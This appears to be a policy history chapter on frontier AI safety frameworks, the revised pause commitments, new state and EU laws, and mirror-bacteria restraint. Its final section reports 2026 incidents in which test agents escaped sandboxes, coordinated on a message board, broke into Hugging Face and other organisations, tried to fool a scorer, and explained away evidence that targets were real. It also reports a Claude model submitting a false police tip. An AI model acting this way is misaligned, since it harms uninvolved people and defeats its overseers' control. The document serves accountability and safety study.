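Mirror-image bacteria fall between these cases, since they would be unknown organisms that people had made. Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things build proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both.

In December 2024 the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, who had earlier worked towards making a mirror cell, and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. The molecules of such bacteria would be mirror images of those in known life. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might largely miss a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria would probably be unable to infect it. If it could live on nutrients that have no handedness, it might spread through people,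 animals and plants with little to stop it. The scientists thought the technology was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try to make or fund such an organism unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe.

Scientists who warned against making mirror-image cells did not object to making separate mirror-image molecules, which break down slowly in the body and may be useful as drugs. Meetings in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September discussed where to stop. A mirror-image ribosome, the structure that cells use to make proteins, could help chemists produce such drugs, but it would also remove a major obstacle to building a whole mirror cell. Deciding where to stop is a bit like deciding when an AI system counts as dangerous, since each step looks small compared with the last.

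As with AI, people can avoid the danger of mirror bacteria by not building them. There is much less pressure to build them, though, because no company sells them and a laboratory that gives up the idea loses little, whereas AI developers already had products on sale when they wrote their policies. Like Sagan and his colleagues in the dispute over Mars, the scientists put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to go ahead. Anthropic also recommends that developers argue for the safety of their systems, but says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own.

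Mirror bacteria are harder to study safely than AI. The most direct way to learn whether they could infect an animal is to make them, which the scientists want to prevent. Researchers can expose immune cells to individual mirror molecules, but they have to guess how a living, evolving organism would differ. AI developers can test a finished system before they release it, although the test is dangerous if the system can escape.

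Nobody is close to building a mirror bacterium yet, so the scientists' restraint has not been seriously tested. As the technology improves, more laboratories will be able to try, and the unilateralist's curse will apply to them too.

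## 2023–2026: AI developers' advance commitments and what became of them

AI developers have already had to choose between a working technology and their earlier commitments about it, because their models began to reach the thresholds in their own policies within two years. Nobody has yet faced that kind of choice with a working mirror bacterium and a promise not to make one.

### How a frontier safety framework works

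Most frontier safety frameworks consist of what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments. A developer usually follows four steps:

1. It names a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it.
2. It tests each new model for that ability before adding safeguards.
3. If the model reaches the threshold, or the tests cannot rule this out, the developer adds the required safeguards, such as tighter security and monitoring. It then assesses the remaining risk, often by asking testers to attack the safeguards.
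4. If the safeguards are not ready, it holds the model back.

The first three steps cost money, but the fourth can make a company lose its lead over its rivals, and developers have found it the hardest to promise.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, which commits the developer to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe on its list and the developer cannot reduce the risk. But if a rival has already released a model that gives the same help, the new model is no longer unique, so the developer could go ahead without breaking its promise, even though a second dangerous model might make an attack more likely.

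### The Seoul commitments and the compliance studies

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised governments that they would set such thresholds and publish their frameworks. They also agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts twenty signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and three Chinese firms. Eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese firms, had not published a framework by late 2025.

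*International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a November update, found that at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks, more than half of them in 2025. This count is compatible with the earlier one, though it may include companies that did not sign in Seoul. Publishing a document is the easiest of the Seoul promises to keep and to check.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) looked at conduct as well. It used a detailed rubric, based on eight promises that companies had made to the White House in 2023, to score what 16 companies had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%. On protecting model weights, the files that a thief would need to copy a model, the average was 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on this measure, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

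A company that guarded its weights well but disclosed nothing about it would also have scored zero, so the 17% partly measures secrecy. Companies have some reason to withhold security details that could help thieves. The researchers wanted companies to disclose how they meet their promises in a form that others can verify, because outsiders currently cannot tell whether a company that discloses nothing is careful or careless.

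None of these studies could show whether a company would hold back a model, since that could be tested only when a model reached a threshold. In 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or said they could not rule out that further testing would show the models had crossed a threshold.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if they outgrew its ability to follow its own safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that requirement in February 2026.

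The company gave competition as one of its main reasons. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's view that "unilateral commitments" made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic also cited the lack of effective regulation. A board member preferred to respond flexibly rather than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus commits himself in advance by having his crew tie him to the mast, so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

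Some critics had believed that Anthropic had bound itself to its Responsible Scaling Policy. One of them, commenting on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled Anthropic employees using the image of being tied to the mast more than a dozen times. The employees had contrasted the policy with vaguer promises and told the commenter to hold the company to it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some had concluded that no lab's safety promises were worth anything.

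There is no public evidence that Anthropic trained a model while its old rule required a pause. It changed the rule openly, much as NASA reclassified the Curiosity rover before launch so that the rover complied. But Anthropic made the change less than nine months before it told investors that it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research. Others can't rely much on a promise that a developer can withdraw as the threshold approaches, even if the developer never technically breaks it.

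Anthropic did later slow down without being obliged to. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as its developers intend). Its CEO, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident had prompted the delay. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders cannot hold the company to that statement because it includes no test or threshold.

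Anthropic keeps revising its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Frequent revision makes sense when the technology changes this fast, but critics then have to check which promises were in force on a given date.

### OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds. A "high" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs safeguards before release. A "critical" model could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025).

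The critical threshold first mattered on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a coming model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and promised to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required.

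Eleven days later OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. The company said most of the document dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). One of its unreleased models had also broken into another company's systems during a test. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

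This exposes a weakness in if-then rules. If a developer underestimates a model, the condition never seems to be met, and the safeguards stay off when they are needed. OpenAI responded by requiring monitoring when it uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) on any model at or above the level of Sol, an earlier model. The new system checks every token (a small piece of text that a model reads or writes) and is designed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. It adds about 20% to the computing required. OpenAI also paused training for about two weeks and put its largest run on hold.

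On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the critical threshold. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two days later OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with what the company's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections against harmful hacking.

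Only 27 days passed between the first warning and the release. The framework clearly had some effect, because OpenAI spent computing power and time it would rather have used elsewhere. But OpenAI had set the threshold itself, and within about a month it ran the tests, judged the safeguards sufficient and began rewriting the rules. This speed meant that the public had to trust one company's judgement on the first model it had ever placed in its most dangerous category, though it does not show that the safeguards were poor.

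OpenAI has since let in more outsiders. On 16 November it announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce were starting assessments from inside the company (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The arrangement covers conflicts of interest, disputes and what the assessors may publish. It resembles NASA's hiring of Bionetics to check the contractor's work on Viking, except that Bionetics answered to NASA, not to the contractor it was checking.

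### From promises to legal duties

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for failing to follow its framework. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers.

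However, the company still writes the framework and may change it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. If SB 53 had been in force in 2023, California could have penalized Anthropic for ignoring its promise to pause, but not for deleting that promise.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same revenue threshold. It shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's new law, SB 315, addresses the problem of companies evaluating themselves. The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in July 2026 that it was the first in the country to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits do not begin until 2028, a long delay given that a model can go from first warning to release in four weeks.

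The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since 2 August 2026, it has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of the riskiest models must report serious incidents without undue delay, and an accompanying voluntary code sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts models still being tested outside the Commission's powers. If they are right, the Act is weakest during testing, which is when OpenAI's model broke out.

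For a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year, California's $1 million fine equals about ten and a half minutes of revenue, while the European maximum would be $1.5 billion, or eleven days of revenue. A company might still obey California's law to protect its reputation or avoid a lawsuit, but the fine alone would hardly affect a decision about a major release.

Using computing power to decide which models the rules cover leaves another gap. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, 2026), while California's threshold is 10²⁶. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶, including some that advanced the frontier. California's statute also counts later fine-tuning, which Kaplan's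 figures may not include. Even so, some of the world's strongest models could fall outside its definition. The threshold has the same flaw as COSPAR's spore limit, because it relies on a quantity that officials can count easily but that is only loosely related to the danger.

### Proposals to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, including Amodei and staff at OpenAI, Google and Meta. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) put the total above 1,200 by the next day. The signatories asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development so that, like the procedures in the SETI Declaration, they would be ready if they were needed.

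Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the obstacle as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did. Suppose, with invented figures, that two laboratories each earn $8 billion if both slow down and $5 billion if both race. If only one races, it earns $10 billion and the other $2 billion. Racing earns more whether or not the rival slows down. A penalty would have to exceed $3 billion to make slowing down the better choice in both cases, far more than any penalty in the American state laws. Unlike the unilateralist's curse, which arises among people who all want the common good, this problem would remain even if both laboratories agreed exactly about the danger.

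In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for companies to improve their models more slowly. Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two would now be very useful. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Amodei wanted governments to require this of other developers too, and to support agreements between companies, some of which would be legally difficult without government help.

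President Trump's response was a voluntary accord, which technology executives signed at the White House on 29 September. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that they accepted four layers of oversight, including internal controls, independent audits and scrutiny by company boards, while the government considered making the terms binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

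Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, outlined a law. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes its main provisions:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations that they license, would test the models.
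- Evaluators would work inside every frontier company.
- The government could block a release, and also training or internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- A model with significantly greater abilities could not help to improve later models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen the wait.

The waiting period targets recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build a better one. People would have time to examine a model before it influenced its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

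Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated how much delay these measures would cause. If the 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it continued throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. The six-week training delay would hold back dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the model's estimate of this delay is slightly too low.

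These medians come from very uncertain forecasts, but the reasoning behind the comparison is sound. Waits repeated with every model add up, while a single delay to training leaves the researchers free to work on something else. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That may well be true of the commercial cost, but the commercial cost doesn't measure how much safety the delay adds.

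Lifland goes much further than Amodei and wants an immediate pause in AI research, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to control very capable systems. Lifland expects it to take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. If so, a slowdown in the US alone cannot be enough.

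### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He argued that risk assessments and audits have fixed costs, which a large company with one family of models can absorb but a business with many small custom models cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Sacks also objected to a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of what he associated with leading models (EconoTimes, 2026, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

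Fixed costs do burden small companies more. A $5 million audit would take 5% of the revenue of a company earning $100 million, but 0.01% of the revenue of one earning $50 billion. Lawmakers can exempt small companies by revenue, as California and New York did, but this also exempts small companies with dangerous models. Safety advocates worry particularly about models that anyone can download and alter. Raising the computing cutoff would be a poor solution if Kaplan's figures are right, since it would also exempt some of the largest companies' best models.

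Sacks had asked in September why companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). They don't need it, and OpenAI had already paused some of its training in August. Anthropic disclosed its own delay in November. But a company acting alone can only slow itself, and if its rivals carry on, it may fall behind without making anyone much safer.

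Dave Karpf distrusts the companies for a different reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees that the race is dangerous and wants regulation, but notes that Anthropic was winning when its head proposed to slow everyone down. A slowdown can preserve the leader's position. This is a good reason to keep Anthropic from drafting the law, but it doesn't make outside testing a bad idea. By 2 December, eleven weeks after the first essay, VandeHei and Allen could point to no new laws and no real enforcement.

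### Who writes the limit and who can waive it

A panel of space agency representatives and independent scientists draws up COSPAR's limits, and a private American mission also needs the FAA's approval before launch. AI developers write their own thresholds, and still do under the state laws. NASA is closer to a developer, because its head can rewrite the agency's internal rules, as happened with the Mars limits in 2026. But unlike a developer, NASA doesn't sell what its rules restrict, and it has a planetary protection officer whose job is to raise objections.

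Who can waive a limit differs even more. Curiosity's engineers opened the box of drill bits without permission, but they could not change the mission's category themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic each decide whether their own rules still apply to a model they want to release. The European Commission's power over market access, and the blocking power that Amodei proposes, would move that decision outside the company. Amodei's version would be closer to a launch licence, because it could stop a model before its training was finished.

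Competition can improve companies' behaviour. Amodei says he asked recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then took more interest in it. This probably works best for practices that require little sacrifice and are easy to see, so it is less likely to work for a long pause, which meets neither condition.

Anthropic's case for dropping its promise to pause closely resembles one from 1967, when Bruce Murray and his colleagues argued that American engineers should be free to relax their precautions against contaminating Mars if the Soviets would not show theirs. Carl Sagan's side replied that one lighted match in a dry forest does not justify another. That reply applies to AI too, because a second reckless developer adds to the danger from the first. But sterilising an American lander did not make Soviet landers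 more likely to contaminate Mars, whereas a careful developer that pauses may lose customers, staff and influence to a careless one. Anthropic therefore had a better argument than Murray did for refusing to be bound alone, and the same argument supports a rule that also binds its rivals.

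## 2026: AI agents outside their test environments

During tests in 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) from both OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet and broke into the computers of organisations that had no part in the tests. These incidents contradicted the assumption in frontier safety frameworks that a model stays inside the laboratory while its developer finds out what it can do.

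### The break-in at Hugging Face

One of OpenAI's tests of hacking skill is ExploitGym, a set of 898 puzzles in which an agent must attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents work in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. OpenAI runs the test without the safeguards it puts on its customers' models, to measure the most a model can do.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign of trouble to 12 May. During a training run, an agent could not reach a file it needed and left a note for other agents on a software service they shared. Others found the note and added their own, and the service became a message board, which nobody at OpenAI had intended. By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet through the service.

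An internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' heavy use crashed the shared service. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders blocked the route the agents had used and let the hacking tests resume on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for that response did not know about the message board.

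The agents were back on the internet a day later. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, might hold material about their puzzles. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and said it matched the "agentic attacker" the industry had been forecasting (Cyber Daily).

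On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later an alarm went off at OpenAI because agents were breaking into its research computers. Investigators linked the two incidents on 20 July and told Hugging Face, and OpenAI told the public the next day. Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI failed to notice for a week, though the dates OpenAI gave make it eight days.

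### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, work at its offices for six days. One of the three, Greenblatt, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents were on the message board between 7 and 13 July. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, by noze, says that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, that about 700 of the agents joined the attack, and that the investigators took no payment.

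OpenAI had first told the public that its models were trying to steal solutions. The investigators found that within four hours the agents already had a way to cheat on any of the puzzles. The agents then spent days trying to learn how the scoring program worked and to make it accept their cheating, because they had read that it also checked how an agent got its answer. OpenAI later confirmed this and added that its own version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised the agents' scores.

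The test itself was partly responsible for the hacking. It included 198 puzzles that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and OpenAI had trained the main model involved to be persistent. Those puzzles made up 22% of the set but 93% of the puzzles that agents discussed on the board. Still, being given an impossible task did not force agents to hack. Some read the board, called the hacking "clearly unethical" and left.

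Other agents deferred to the group. One noted that it should not harm a real company's systems, then carried on when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Sharing information and deferring to others are among the standard remedies for the unilateralist's curse, but here they spread one agent's mistake to the rest. These remedies help only if the others' judgement is sound and reasonably independent.

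### Claude in other people's systems

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and began searching the records of 141,006 earlier ones. By the next day it had found three incidents, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left a connection open.

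The three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that its target was real, but continued in all four runs. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns against reading much into three cases.

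Six runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, which would mean about 43 break-ins in a million runs. Developers can run many trials, which makes AI easier to study than Martian microbes but also makes rare failures almost certain. The rate depends heavily on the set-up. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own tests, and the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model used fake identities to deceive people and tried to plant malicious code, Liu and Gold reported for CNN.

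In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR, Anthropic discovered that its first search had missed some records. Among them it found a fourth incident, a break-in from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)). Preparing for the review had therefore led Anthropic to the break-in before METR reported anything.

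### The false police tip

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a milder group of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data behind a fee or access code, and got around limits on its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases Claude could not finish a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

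The case that drew the most attention happened on 18 July. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site's records showed the tip marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to the police (Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)).

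| | Hugging Face break-in | Claude in a partner's tests | Police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | July 2026, with signs from May | From January 2026 | 18 July 2026 |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI on 19–20 July | Anthropic on 23–24 July, and in August for the January case | Anthropic, more than two months later |
| Who was told | Hugging Face, 20 July | Irregular and the first three organisations, from 27 July | The police, 7 October; also the White House |
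| When the public learned | The attack on 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 30 July and 9 September | 9 October |
| Who investigated | Hugging Face, OpenAI with the security firm CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood | Anthropic with Irregular; METR to review | Anthropic |
| What changed | OpenAI locked away the main model, paused some training and extended its monitoring to tests | Anthropic paused hacking tests, added live monitoring and set rules for partners | Anthropic suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations |

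Most of the delay came before anyone at the developer knew there was anything to report. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and Anthropic began notifying organisations three days after finding the first incidents. The police waited 81 days to be told, but *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic took more than two months to find out, so it can have known for at most about 19 of those days. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, so it would not have shortened the delay before that.

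OpenAI calculates that a monitoring system like the one it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic admitted that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations. It had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of them, after they had finished.

Anthropic will keep live internet access off until it has confirmed its security and monitoring measures, according to a summary on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR (2026). The company thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but accepts that people give Claude vague tasks every day. A fix that worked only with carefully written tests would do little to help those people.

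### The developers' defence and the critics' reply

Anthropic described the October cases as having "minimal real-world impact", and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. Both companies also argue that they run such tests to find out what a model can do before release, and that the safeguards on released models would have blocked or flagged the behaviour. OpenAI has some evidence for this. When it repeated the puzzles with the instructions and software that ChatGPT users get, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases.

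That is a good defence of the products but a weaker one of the tests, because developers run their newest models with the fewest restraints in tests. Even Apollo's regulators would not test the quarantine laboratory with a real germ, for fear of a leak. AI developers unintentionally ran much the same experiment, affecting people who had not agreed to it.

The small impact was also partly luck. The tip was marked as spam in the police website's records, so the outcome is little evidence of how well Anthropic's controls worked, just as a sterile Moon was little evidence of how well NASA's did. The police objected that "Unsolved cases involve real victims, grieving families and investigators". They called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026).

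On 30 July, Anthropic called the break-ins closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later it partly revised this account, blaming both operational security and two alignment problems, a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task and a habit of explaining away evidence that the target was real. It had described both alignment problems in earlier reports on its models.

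After the incidents, Anthropic also paused its riskier training for several weeks. A critic quoted by Fortune wanted the next pause to come "proactively", before anyone lost control of an agent. Developers can answer that the incidents showed them what to fix, but OpenAI had its first warnings in May, and a pause on 27 June would have been early enough to protect Hugging Face.

### The lawsuit and the European inquiries

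California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI's technical report may help the state, because it records the warnings and the advice not to stop the run. This gives companies an incentive to publish less, so that their opponents have less to quote. A legal duty to preserve and hand over incident records would reduce that incentive.

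The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) said the European Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Commission would first have to answer the argument that the EU's AI Act exempts research.

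### Compared with Apollo and SETI

NASA's managers knew about the faults in their quarantine because David Sencer had written to the head of the agency about them. At OpenAI, the warnings seem to have stopped at a lower level of the organization, much as news of Curiosity's drill bits did. Anthropic had not verified that the connection was closed and did not know it was open. It now asks partners to check that a sandbox is isolated before every evaluation.

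OpenAI's problem is easier to fix than NASA's because it requires a rule about who must be told of an alarm rather than a change of priorities. The company has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, the staff had in effect done the opposite, letting the activity continue by default.

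Outside control before the event was weaker in 2026 than in 1969. Apollo's regulators had to certify the laboratory, though they did so reluctantly and late, whereas OpenAI alone decided that its sandbox was good enough and that the tests could resume. The British institute's own tests show that an outsider would not necessarily have done better. But the institute published its account on 4 August and no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking tests.

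Disclosure was far quicker than in 1969. The public waited decades for a full account of the Apollo leaks, while OpenAI admitted its role within a day of discovering it and published a technical report five weeks later. It may have had little choice, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack. Anthropic was under less pressure to disclose, since the two organisations it had managed to reach by 30 July had noticed nothing until it told them.

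SETI's practice of checking a signal before announcing it would have been a poor guide for these incidents. The BLC1 team could take ten months to explain its signal because nobody was in danger while it worked, but a company whose systems an agent has entered needs to change its passwords at once. Although OpenAI's first account was wrong about the motive, it gave other companies an early warning and led Anthropic to find its own incidents.

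Outside access is the clearest improvement on Apollo, although it had narrow limits. METR and Redwood published their findings on the same day as OpenAI's report, and stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise (beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026)). But three people working for six days would each have had to read almost 3,900 messages a day to cover all 70,000.

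The records were not fully reliable either. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Astronomers can check a signal by pointing another telescope at the star, but outsiders had few ways to check OpenAI's logs. The best was the evidence from the victim, Hugging Face, which set it out in its own 23-page report (Fortune).

METR asked AI companies in July to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the causes of the worst ones, or at least review the company's work (The Decoder). The August investigation only partly met that request, because OpenAI set the period it covered as 7 to 13 July, which excluded the decision not to stop the run on 27 June. The public has only OpenAI's account of that decision, and in August the company was still reviewing how it had handled the early warnings.
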